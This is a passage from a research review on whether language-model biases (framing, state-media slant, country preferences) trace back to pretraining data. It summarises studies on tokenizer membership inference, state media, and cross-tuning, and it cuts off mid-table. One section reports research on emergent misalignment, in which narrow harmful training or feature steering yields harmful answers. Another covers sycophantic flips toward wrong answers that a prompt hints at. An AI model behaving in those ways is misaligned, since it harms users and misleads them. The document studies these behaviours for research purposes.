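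When the researchers tested the method on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five languages, its typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. The error rose to about 1.3 points for mixtures of five English sources, such as books, Wikipedia and academic papers, because they use much the same words. For commercial tokenizers, the method estimates that the training data was 39% non-English for GPT-4o and 3.2% for GPT-3.5.

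The main risk in inferring a model's training data from its tokenizer is that the developer may have trained the two on different mixtures. For the first LLaMA model, Hayase and colleagues infer that the tokenizer's data was 23.1% books and 11.3% English web text. Meta reported 4.5% books and 82% web crawl data for the model. The researchers suspect Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. Some developers also keep their tokenizers closed, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

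Newer work tries to detect individual websites. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained tokenizers on about half of 4,133 websites and tried to tell which half they had used. Common strings become tokens whether or not a given site is in the sample, but a rare string may become a token only because a single site repeats it. For instance, OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data.

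The best test by Tong and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.771. The AUC is the probability that a site from the training sample scores higher than a site from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Jain and colleagues raised it to 0.875 by measuring how much of a site's text consists of rare tokens. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the sites outside the sample, their test correctly flagged 36.8% of the sites in it.

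Tokenizers take little compute to train, so researchers can train some without data from a given site and measure the false positive rate directly, which is impossible with a large model. Those rates apply to tokenizers the researchers trained themselves, on data they could sample from. For a commercial tokenizer, an outsider has to guess what the rest of the training data looked like.

Outsiders cannot learn about framing in the corpus from the tokenizer, however well they analyze it. Byte-pair encoding usually splits text into words first and never merges across word boundaries, so the merge list cannot show whether recommendations follow "90% survive" more often than "10% die". An estimate of the corpus's mixture is still useful for deciding how much weight to give books, code or each language in a proxy corpus.

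### Proxy corpora from the same web crawls

A proxy corpus is an open body of text that stands in for the closed one. The usual justification is that both draw heavily on crawls of the public web, so they probably contain similar material even if many pages differ.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used a proxy corpus to study emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained further on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. The researchers took four open-weight models with closed corpora and looked for features, meaning patterns of internal activity, that became stronger after such training. They then strengthened single features in well-behaved models. Strengthening one feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with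 at most 35% after the harmful training.

To see what text these features respond to, Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web pages from Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, by how strongly they activated each feature. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

Training on the retrieved pages did not reliably make models misaligned. After Vetter and colleagues cleaned up the pages and paired them with prompts, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When another model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random pages gave a rate of 4.0% in the same model and settings. So the subject matter contributed, but the format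 or the machine-written style also mattered.

In their limitations section, Vetter and colleagues say their method identifies the kind of content that may have shaped the features, not the models' actual training documents. They also say it doesn't show that this content caused the features. The failed training runs don't rule out this cause, since training a finished chat model on a thousand pages is very different from pretraining.

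Vetter and colleagues needed a proxy corpus that contained the right kind of page, and sampled equally from 24 topics to make this likely. A study of framing also needs the proxy to match the closed corpus in how common each kind of page is, because the association between a frame and a conclusion depends on those proportions. A developer's filters can change the proportions without changing the text of any page.

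The previous section's invented data came half from hospital leaflets and half from news reports, and the association was 30 points. If a developer's quality filter kept all the leaflets but only one in five news reports, the association would fall to 22.5 points. Licensed books and machine-written text, which a web crawl may lack, could raise or lower it further.

### What disclosure rules yield

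The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets what it calls a common minimal baseline for these summaries. Providers use the template to report the types and sizes of their data and to list sources, including public datasets, licensed data and scraped content, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. They must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

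The duty took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found 80 summaries. It reports that many problems remain, including vague and incomplete information.

California's AB 2013 requires less detail. Developers had until 1 January 2026 to post a high-level summary of their training datasets covering 12 categories of information. PlainStamp's *California AB 2013*, an unofficial guide, says that developers may give the number of data points in general ranges.

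OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents under the California law. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on all 12 categories, and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both rely on broad descriptions rather than details about particular datasets. Judging by these accounts, neither document is detailed enough for outsiders to test a claim about framing.

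A fully completed EU template wouldn't be enough either, because it lists sources and sizes rather than text. A researcher could still collect pages from the websites it lists and build a proxy corpus closer to the real one than a general crawl, although the developer may have used only some of each site's pages.

### From presence to frequency

Suppose a completion test shows that a model has memorised a leaflet that says "90% survive" and recommends an operation. In one possible corpus, 70% of passages that say "90% survive" recommend the operation, compared with 30% of those that say "10% die". In another, both figures are 50%. The leaflet could appear in either corpus, so finding it doesn't help us tell which one the model was trained on. Finding more memorised passages would help only a little, because models mostly memorise passages that many sites copy, and these may not be typical.

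Testing a claim about framing requires frequencies from the training data, which researchers can only estimate from open text when the model is closed. They should ideally compute the frame-conclusion association in several open corpora with different sources and filters, and report the range rather than a single figure. C4 and much of Dolma 3 both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so agreement between them may only mean that they contain the same pages. Adding a corpus of books and one of forum posts would give a range that better reflects the uncertainty, and researchers can use a tokenizer or a published summary of the training data as a guide to weighting the corpora.

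The range also determines which predictions are worth testing. If the association is between 15 and 25 points for surgery and between −2 and 5 points for vaccines, the pretraining explanation predicts a larger framing gap for surgery, whichever corpus is closest to the developer's. If the two ranges overlapped heavily, the predicted order would depend on the choice of proxy, and the model's answers on those two topics would not be evidence for or against the explanation.

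## Natural contrasts: the case of state media and prompt language

Outsiders can't edit a closed corpus, but they can look for differences that already exist in it. A natural contrast is a difference that arose for reasons unrelated to the research and can stand in for a change an experimenter would make. If writers in one language praise something that writers in another language criticise, a tester can check whether a model trained on both gives answers that differ in the same way between the two languages.

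Prompt language can provide a natural contrast because a model tends to draw more heavily on its Chinese training text when the prompt is in Chinese. When the same model answers a question in two languages, its size, architecture and release date cannot explain a difference between the answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this contrast in *State media control influences large language models* to test whether government control of the news affects commercial models' answers.

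A question and its translation are not equivalent frames, because the language gives the model information about the person asking. The paper is useful here for its method of linking six studies, most of which address a doubt left by an earlier one.

### State-scripted text in an open corpus

In the first study, Waight and colleagues asked whether text from the Chinese state is common enough in web data to matter. They searched the almost 190 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and compared them with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

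A document counted as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in a state-coordinated article. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%. Overall, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. The rate was 3% to 24% for documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, and close to the overall rate for documents about football or the weather.

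For comparison, the researchers ran the same kind of search for text from Chinese Wikipedia and matched 0.13% of the documents, about a twelfth as many. They also report a ratio of 41 to 1, but for that figure they counted Wikipedia pages by web address, which misses copies on other sites.

These figures suggest that state-scripted text is probably common enough in web crawls to have some effect. They do not show that commercial developers kept it. Filtering it out would have taken more than blocking official websites, because only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

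### Completion tests on commercial models

The second study looked for the same text in closed models. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and another 1,000 that were typical of the other text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the continuation was close to the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for the other phrases.

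Official language is formulaic, so a model might guess the ending of a phrase without having seen it. To test this, the researchers counted how many different ways each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. By this measure, the state phrases were harder to guess.

The developers had evidently not filtered out all text of this kind. The completion rate does not measure how much of it they kept, because the researchers deliberately chose common phrases, and the models could have learned some of them from quotations in foreign newspapers. A model can also memorise a slogan without becoming more favourable to the government that wrote it.

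### Further training on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text can change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with very little Chinese in its original training data, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They did this separately with three corpora:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
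- general Chinese web text of similar length, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media

Each version then received the same, mostly English, instruction tuning and answered 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a base version, which had received the instruction tuning but none of the Chinese documents. The version further trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

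All three corpora made the model more favourable, so almost any Chinese text would have produced some of the increase. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then general web text. Neither the Chinese language nor the broad subject of the news can explain the extra effect of scripting. However, the matching used wide categories such as business and local politics, so differences in subject within a category could still contribute.

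The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Some changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the base version said yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

This study shows that state-scripted text can change a model's answers. It does not establish whether such text did so in GPT or Claude, partly because the researchers trained Llama on the new documents last, which gave them more influence than they would have in the middle of ordinary pretraining. The effect was also weaker when the researchers translated the instruction data into Chinese, which suggests that a developer's post-training in Chinese could hide some of it.

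Training on Chinese text had the strongest effect on answers in Chinese and a weaker effect on answers in languages with a similar script, such as Japanese. If commercial models learned from state media in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

To test that prediction, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions about leaders, institutions and political systems in both languages. They translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine assistants, who did not know which prompt had produced which answer, then chose the one more favourable to the subject of the question. For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries and their leaders, they chose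 it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

The contrast between the two percentages is a difference in differences. This method compares two groups on some difference, then subtracts the result for the group that the supposed cause should not affect. Here, each percentage already compares two languages, with 50% meaning no difference. Subtracting the result for other countries from the result for China gives

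(75.3 − 50) − (52.8 − 50) = 22.5 percentage points

The subtraction removes anything that makes answers to Chinese prompts seem more favourable on every subject. Chinese answers might be more polite, for example, or translation might soften criticism. Either would raise both percentages and cancel out. The remainder estimates the effect of state media only if the language gap would have been the same for both groups of questions without state media.

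That assumption is doubtful, partly because the 52.8% average combines questions about other countries on which most assistants preferred the Chinese-prompted answer with others on which most preferred the English-prompted one. A larger audit of four GPT and Claude models, which used a language model as the judge, found similar variation between countries. Chinese prompts produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in several models, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. If Chinese state media praises friendly governments, questions about Russia and North Korea belong in the affected group, and counting them as controls makes the 22.5 points an underestimate. Subjects that state media rarely covers would make a better control.

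Other causes could affect only the questions about China, and the subtraction cannot remove them:

- Chinese writers may think well of their own country without any direction from the state.
- A model may infer that someone who writes in Chinese is probably from China and defer to the views it expects that person to hold.
- Post-training may have made the model more careful about criticising China in Chinese, and one study of open models traces geopolitical bias to post-training.

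Stronger models also showed the language gap. In the larger audit, the judge preferred the Chinese-prompted answer about China 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Correcting the judge's errors with a sample of human ratings made little difference to the results.

The same paper shows that the developer can matter too. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions. But this compares two models, so it has the confounders that comparing languages within one model avoids.

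### Questions from real users

Researchers can unintentionally write questions that exaggerate an effect. "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" invites a more polarised answer than most people's questions would. In the fifth study, Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 822 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every commercial model again answered more favourably when the prompt was in Chinese.

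This makes the researchers' choice of questions an unlikely cause of the difference, and it shows that the difference can reach ordinary users. But the study had no questions about other subjects, so we can't subtract the difference between languages that would appear on any subject. Deference, national pride and post-training could explain its result as well as they explain the fourth study's.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

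China might be a special case, so the sixth study covered 37 other countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, which means that text in the language mostly comes from one media system. Waight and colleagues asked GPT and Claude models about each country's institutions, leaders and political system, in the national language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the models answered more favourably in its national language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the languages or were somewhat more favourable in English.

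The English answers could have produced this pattern if English-language writers are harsher about countries with an unfree press. To check, the researchers replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese as the comparison language. The results held except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

They also asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages, to check whether models were simply more positive in languages such as Turkmen or Vietnamese. In general, the models were not more positive about these two countries in those languages, although languages from countries with little press freedom produced somewhat more favourable answers about China.

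The sixth study also weakens the deference explanation. A model that flattered users by praising their country should do so in Danish as much as in Turkmen. Deference could explain the results only if the model treated Danes as likely to criticise their government and Turkmens as likely to support theirs. Deliberate post-training is also a less likely cause here, because an American developer has no obvious reason to make answers in Turkmen favour Turkmenistan's government.

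The result is still a correlation across 37 countries that differ in many ways besides press freedom. Poorer countries may have less independent writing online even without censorship, and people may write about their governments more respectfully in some cultures than in others. Both explanations attribute the result to training data, so they would support the general claim that the data is the cause but contradict the specific claim about state control.

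### Limits and criticism

Waight and colleagues argue that state influence on training data is the explanation that best fits all six studies, though they do not claim that any one study is decisive. They name two main limits. Their measure of state-coordinated media captures only part of what the state influences, and none of their experiments can show how a commercial model would behave if it had never trained on such text.

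This kind of argument is weakest when one alternative explanation fits several of the results. A different alternative explanation for each study would be unconvincing, but post-training could explain the difference between Chinese and English in both the fourth and fifth studies. The first three studies show that state media text is available, that models have learned some of it and that it can change their answers, but not how much of the difference in GPT or Claude it explains.

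A flyingpenguin blog post, *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington*, argues that the paper's criteria apply equally to American narratives in English-language sources. This matters for interpreting the 75.3%, which measures a gap between two languages and doesn't show that the English answer is neutral. The gap could still come from training data even if both sides were slanted.

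The commentary *State Media Influences LLM Responses* mentions 2025 research in which models expressed different moral attitudes in different languages. Prompt language can evidently change answers on matters that have little to do with state media. The subtraction removes such differences only if they are the same for questions about China and questions about other countries.

The models in the paper are also old, and their developers have essentially retired them, according to the researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The researchers therefore repeated their analyses with newer models and report that the findings hold. For example, GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship with press freedom across 38 countries. An independent replication would be stronger evidence, but the pattern is evidently not confined to models from 2023 and 2024.

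### Adapting the design to framing

A framing study could use the same contrast to look for associations between frames and conclusions in the training text. Suppose writers in language A usually recommend an operation after "90% survive" and advise against it after "10% die", while writers in language B use the two phrases interchangeably. If a model learned its framing sensitivity from such text, its framing gap for that operation should be larger when prompted in A than in B.

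The two frames can be strictly equivalent here because the tester compares them within each language. The tester measures the framing gap in both languages for one decision where the association differs between the languages and for a control decision where it does not. The figures below are invented.

| Invented framing gaps | Language A | Language B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation (association stronger in A) | 30 points | 15 points | 15 points |
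| Home loan (association equal in A and B) | 12 points | 8 points | 4 points |

The difference in differences is 15 − 4 = 11 points. The 4 points for the home loan might come from a negation that sounds more awkward in A or a general tendency to hedge in B. If the tester uses the same sentence pattern for both decisions, these causes should affect both about equally and cancel out.

The work by Waight and colleagues also suggests that the contrast can work outside politics, but that it may be weak. They asked models in 56 languages at what age children should receive particular vaccines, and looked at cases where a country's official schedule differs from the American one. GPT-4o gave the country's own answer an estimated 8% of the time when 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and 16.8% of the time when 98% did. But the most common answer in any language followed the American schedule.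 If English text influences framing as much, the model's framing gaps will differ less between languages than the text does.

The effect on framing could be even weaker because framing habits are not worded very consistently. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large amount of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Framing habits are spread over thousands of writers who never agreed on common wording, so a tester should expect smaller differences than those for state media.

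Professional and lay writing offer a similar contrast within one language, so the test needs no translation. Hospital reviews may quote death rates routinely, whatever their authors think of an operation, while patients' forums may mention them mainly as a warning. If a search of open text confirms this, a tester can present the same decision in the style of each. The framing effect should be larger in the forum-style prompt.

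The drawback is that a prompt's style also indicates who is asking. Post-training may have taught the model to warn patients more than doctors, which could produce the same result. Control decisions help only if the difference in how the model treats patients and doctors is the same on every subject.

### Changes in usage around a training cutoff

A change over time can also serve as a natural contrast. Suppose a medical authority tells hospitals to quote survival rates as well as death rates, instead of death rates alone. Models with a training cutoff before the change would have only the old style in their training data, while later models would also have some of the new style. If the old style caused the framing gap, the gap should shrink in the later models.

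The expected effect is small, because a later corpus still contains the old text. Say that the frame-conclusion association is 30 points in the old text and zero in the new, and that new text makes up 5% of the later corpus's passages with each wording. The association in the later corpus is then

0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 0 = 28.5 points

Even if the model's gap followed the association exactly, it would fall by only 1.5 points. When recommendations are about evenly split, detecting that fall takes roughly 17,000 independent answers to each wording from each model. The method is therefore practical only for topics where most of the text is new, such as a recently approved drug.

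The main problem with comparing successive versions of a closed model is that size, post-training and reasoning change along with the data, and a larger sample would not separate their effects. The comparison also has only one model on each side of the change, so the tester cannot tell how much the gap would vary between training runs on the same data.

The cutoff date is also uncertain. A developer may have stopped collecting some sources long before the official cutoff, or may have added newer text during post-training. The later corpus may contain advice written by earlier models, along with published framing tests and their results. The developer may also have withdrawn the old version, which would prevent testers from asking it more questions.

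The state media project shows how hard it is to interpret comparisons between model versions. Messing, a co-author of the paper, reports that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the paper. The newer models' training data may contain more state media, but these models may also just be better at memorising text.

A before-and-after test is better with a control topic, one where usage did not change. The tester measures how much the gap changed between versions on the topic where usage changed, then subtracts the change on the control topic. This removes changes that affect all advice, such as a general increase in caution. It does not remove the effect of a change in post-training aimed at medical advice, which would affect a medical topic more than a financial one. Two medical topics would make a better pair, ideally with several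 versions from before usage changed to check whether their gaps moved together then.

### A test that could fail

Comparing languages within one model avoids most of these problems, so it is the better place to start. A tester could measure frame-conclusion associations in several open corpora of Chinese and English text, then select 60 decisions where the association differs between the languages by at least 20 points in every corpus. The association should be stronger in Chinese for 30 of them and stronger in English for the other 30. Finding enough such decisions may be difficult, and native speakers of both languages would have to check that each pair of frames is equivalent.

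If training data is the cause, the model's framing gap should be larger in Chinese for the first 30 decisions and in English for the other 30. A cause that affects a whole language, such as more cautious post-training in English, could not produce both results. Every prompt should also say that the user lives in the same third country, so that the model is less likely to infer the user's nationality from the language.

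For each decision, the tester subtracts the English gap from the Chinese gap, then compares the averages for the two sets of 30. If the model followed the associations fully, the averages would differ by at least 40 points. Influence between languages will probably reduce this, so 20 points is a reasonable prediction to register in advance. If the results for individual decisions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval will extend about 13 points either side of the estimate. A true difference of 20 points would then give an interval above zero nearly nine times out of ten. The tester should count the prediction as failed if the interval includes zero.

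The predicted framing difference may fail to appear because the model pools what it learns from all languages, which would leave no contrast to find. To check for this, the tester can first ask the same model political questions about China in both languages. If the answers differ as Waight and colleagues found but the predicted framing difference does not appear, pooling is an unlikely explanation, and the result counts against the idea that framing gaps follow associations in the training text.

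A successful test would be good evidence that the model learned its framing gaps from text or judgements specific to each language, but it would not show at which stage of training this happened. Annotators who write and rate answers in Chinese probably share the habits of other people who write in Chinese, so their preferences could produce the same pattern as the pretraining corpus.

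## Comparing training stages in open models

Some developers publish a model's base version alongside the chat model, and a few also publish checkpoints, the versions they saved between training stages. A researcher who gives every checkpoint the same test can see at which stage the answers change. A base model and its chat version have the same architecture, size and pretraining text, so a difference in their answers must come from post-training or from how the researcher tested them.

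### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

An early comparison of this kind pointed to post-training as a cause. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3, T5 and Mistral 7B with tuned versions of the same models on three human biases. One was the certainty effect, the tendency to prefer a certain prize to a risky one that is worth more on average. In one version of the question, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the other, both chances are four times as high, so the $3,000 is certain. The bias score is the share of $3,000 answers in the second version minus the share in the first.

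GPT-3 scored 0.00 before tuning, 0.24 after instruction tuning, and 0.67 in a version that also learned from human ratings. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29. T5's rose from 0.09 to 0.17, an increase that could be due to chance. The tuned models also judged arguments more by whether the conclusion was believable, a tendency called belief bias.

None of the three biases was the framing effect. The researchers had the tuned models write out a choice, but the base models tended to continue with more questions, so for those the researchers compared the probabilities of each possible answer. When the prompt began with a few unrelated example choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, the Mistral base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the tuned model without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. At least one base model could therefore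 show the bias without further training, but the paper left open whether the biases began in pretraining.

### Swapping the instruction data

When a bias increases after instruction tuning, the instruction data may have taught the model the bias or brought out something it had already learned. To separate these explanations, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used cross-tuning, which trains each of two pretrained models on the other's instruction data as well as its own.

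The researchers chose OLMo-7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B. OLMo's instruction data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's instruction data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single instruction and answer. They tuned both models on both datasets and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, producing twelve models. The seeds change the order of the training examples and the starting values of the trained weights.

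If instruction data determines the biases, an OLMo and a T5 that were both finetuned on Flan should have similar biases. If the pretrained model determines them, all the OLMo versions should have similar biases, whatever their instruction data.

The researchers scored each model on 32 biases. Thirty came from a benchmark of management decisions, with 1,000 test cases per bias. Each case has a control version and a treatment version that adds something expected to cause the bias. The score, in simplified form, is

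k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the control version, a₂ is the answer to the treatment version, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a bias in the same direction as human bias. For example, the treatment version of an anchoring test first asks whether a manager intends to allocate more than 74% of a resource. A model that allocates 40% in the control version and 60% in the treatment version would score 20/60, or 0.33.

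A model's 32 scores form a list of numbers, or vector, so the researchers could calculate how far apart any two models were. They then grouped the models by pretrained model or by instruction data and compared the groupings. One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares a model's average distance a from the other members of its group with its average distance b from the members of the other group:

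s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score of 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 means that they are not separated. The average score was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. With longer vectors, which used 200 scenario scores for each of 30 biases, the averages were 0.066, 0.034 and 0.006. An algorithm that looked for two groups without labels separated the models by pretrained model, with two exceptions.

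In Itzhak and colleagues' results, models built from the same pretrained model had bias patterns that were on average only 11% closer together than those of models built from different ones (1.183 against 1.327). For instruction data, the difference was 4%. The pretrained model is the better predictor of the two, but most of the distance between models comes from other sources, including the random seed. With the longer vectors, grouping by instruction data also did significantly better than chance. These results support a weaker claim than the one on the paper's project page, which says that pretraining "overwhelmingly determines the model's bias pattern".

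### The framing scores

The framing effect was one of the 32 biases, and its scores show a sharper contrast than the overall clustering.

| Pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2 (three seeds) | Tuned on Flan (three seeds) | Original fully tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 (mean 0.52) | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 (mean 0.47) | 0.35 |
| T5-11B | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 (mean 0.13) | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 (mean 0.11) | 0.44 |

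Among the twelve cross-tuned models, the lowest OLMo framing score (0.32) is above the highest T5 score (0.29). Switching the pretrained model shifts the average score by about 0.38, while switching the instruction data shifts it by about 0.04. The three OLMo versions tuned on Tulu-2 with different random seeds had nearly identical scores on a general knowledge test, but one had half the framing score of another.

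The original versions reverse this order, with T5 at 0.44 and OLMo at 0.35, which complicates the result. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues had used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They had also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. T5's average framing score was 0.33 lower after this reduced tuning than after the original tuning, a difference almost as large as the one between the two pretrained models. Part of that difference could be chance, given how much the scores varied between seeds. But the amount and method of tuning may matter nearly as much as the choice of pretrained model, and swapping the datasets does not test the effect of the amount or the method.

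### Latent and observed bias

Itzhak and colleagues describe their results in terms of latent bias, a pattern that a model acquired in pretraining, and observed bias, the way that pattern appears in its answers. They assume that random seeds change only the observed bias, while instruction data could affect either.

For framing, the latent bias might be a learned link between "10% die" and advice against an operation. A base model that continues a patient's question with more questions would not reveal this link. After instruction tuning, the model answers the patient, and the link produces a framing gap.

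The experiment measured only observed bias. By definition, latent bias originates in pretraining, so calling a bias latent is not evidence of where it came from. The belief bias scores on valid arguments are better evidence. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. After tuning, all six OLMo versions scored below zero and all six T5 versions scored above it, regardless of which instruction data they were tuned on. The T5 scores were small, between 0.06 and 0.11, but the consistent split suggests that the pretrained models differed in some way that did not show up in the base models' scores.

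### A pretrained model is more than its corpus

The main objection to the data explanation is that OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their pretraining text. OLMo learned to predict the next token from the ones before it. T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text, and it uses one component to process the whole input and another to generate the output. They also differ in size and tokenizer. All these differences stay with the pretrained model when researchers swap the instruction data.

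For example, if the way T5 processes a prompt makes it less sensitive to wording, it would have had a lower framing score than OLMo even if it had been trained on OLMo's corpus. In the notation of König and colleagues, the treatment in this experiment is replacing one pretrained model with another, whereas the data-origin claim is about replacing only the pretraining text. Cross-tuning is therefore evidence that the difference comes from the pretrained model, but it doesn't yet show that the corpus is the cause.

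The comparison of 0.38 with 0.04 also depends on which models and datasets the researchers chose. The two pretrained models were very different, but both datasets, Flan and Tulu-2, teach a model to follow instructions. A dataset with thousands of examples in which the advice stays the same across frames might have changed the framing score much more than either did.

Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed the objection about architecture with a second comparison. They took six models that other groups had fully tuned from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. Llama 2 and Mistral have similar architectures, and both learned by next-word prediction. Grouping the six by pretrained model again gave a higher silhouette score (0.096) than grouping them by instruction data (0.014), so the pattern also appears when the pretrained models differ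 less than OLMo and T5 do.

But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible division would come up by chance one time in ten. Llama 2 and Mistral also have closed corpora and differ in other parts of their recipes.

To isolate the effect of the pretraining corpus, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture on different text and then tune each version on the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues rejected this as too expensive, but experiments that edit the pretraining text of smaller models approximate it.

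### Base models that look neutral

Other results seem to point the opposite way. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven base models and their chat versions for bias towards particular countries. Their scenarios describe incidents between two countries, such as one country's military aircraft entering the other's airspace and being shot down. The model has to say which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. The researchers varied which country was the aggressor and which came first.

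Bladon and Bent report scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model sides with a given country. A score of 0 is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in the country's favour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on China before post-training, which is not significantly different from neutral, and +2.91 after it, or odds of about 18 to 1. The base model did not favour China even though, according to Bladon and Bent, it had learned mainly from Chinese text. This is a problem for the simplest version of the data explanation.

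The base models' scores for China were between −0.73 and −0.15 in six of the seven families. Bladon and Bent call these scores near neutral, although −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. The exception was GLM 4, which scored −1.47. Its published base model may already have been trained on instruction-style data. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the score in the direction associated with the developer's home country or region. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance one time in eight, but a test that also used the size of the shifts gave a p-value of 0.032.

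A neutral score can mean that a model has no preference or that the test did not elicit one. To help tell which, Bladon and Bent measured how much probability each model put on A and B, the only valid answers. The Mistral base model put 0.0004 on them, so its score is almost no evidence of its preferences. Qwen's base model put 0.998 on them, which they take as a sign that the test worked. But a model that ignored the story when choosing a letter would also put nearly all its probability on A and B, and averaging over both orders of the countries would bring its score to about zero. A few questions with obvious answers in the same format would show whether Qwen's base model was using the story.

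Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences that multiple-choice questions do not reveal. They also say they cannot tell in general whether post-training creates the bias or makes an existing one visible to the test. The answer format affects chat models too. The score of Qwen's chat model fell from +2.91 to +0.84 when it explained its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering.

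### A language effect before post-training

The base models were less neutral when the prompt language changed. All seven leaned further towards China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81 log-odds. The probability that seven independent models would all move the same way by chance is about 0.016, or about 0.031 without Mistral, whose base reading is unreliable. Both figures overstate the evidence somewhat, because the models were probably trained on some of the same web text.

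Only five of the seven chat models leaned further towards China in Chinese than in English. The chat models shifted by 0.52 log-odds on average, compared with 0.32 for the base models, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.66). Pretraining could therefore contribute to language gaps like the one that Waight and colleagues attribute to state media, even if post-training accounts for much of a model's overall preference in English.

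### Hints that change a right answer

The other evidence for post-training comes from cues, which are hints in the prompt that point to a wrong answer without giving evidence for it. A cue might be a user's remark that the answer is probably C, an example with the wrong label, or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. Cues add text to the prompt, so prompts with and without a cue are not equivalent frames, but they test a related weakness, which is letting irrelevant text change the answer.

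Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave five base models and their chat versions multiple-choice questions with and without cues. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the suggested wrong answer with it. Four of the five base models had only about 0.2% to 4% as many flips as their chat versions.

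Those counts exaggerate the contrast because the base models got fewer questions right to begin with, so they had fewer chances to flip. The table below instead gives flips as a share of the pairs in which the model either flipped or kept its right answer.

| Model family | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
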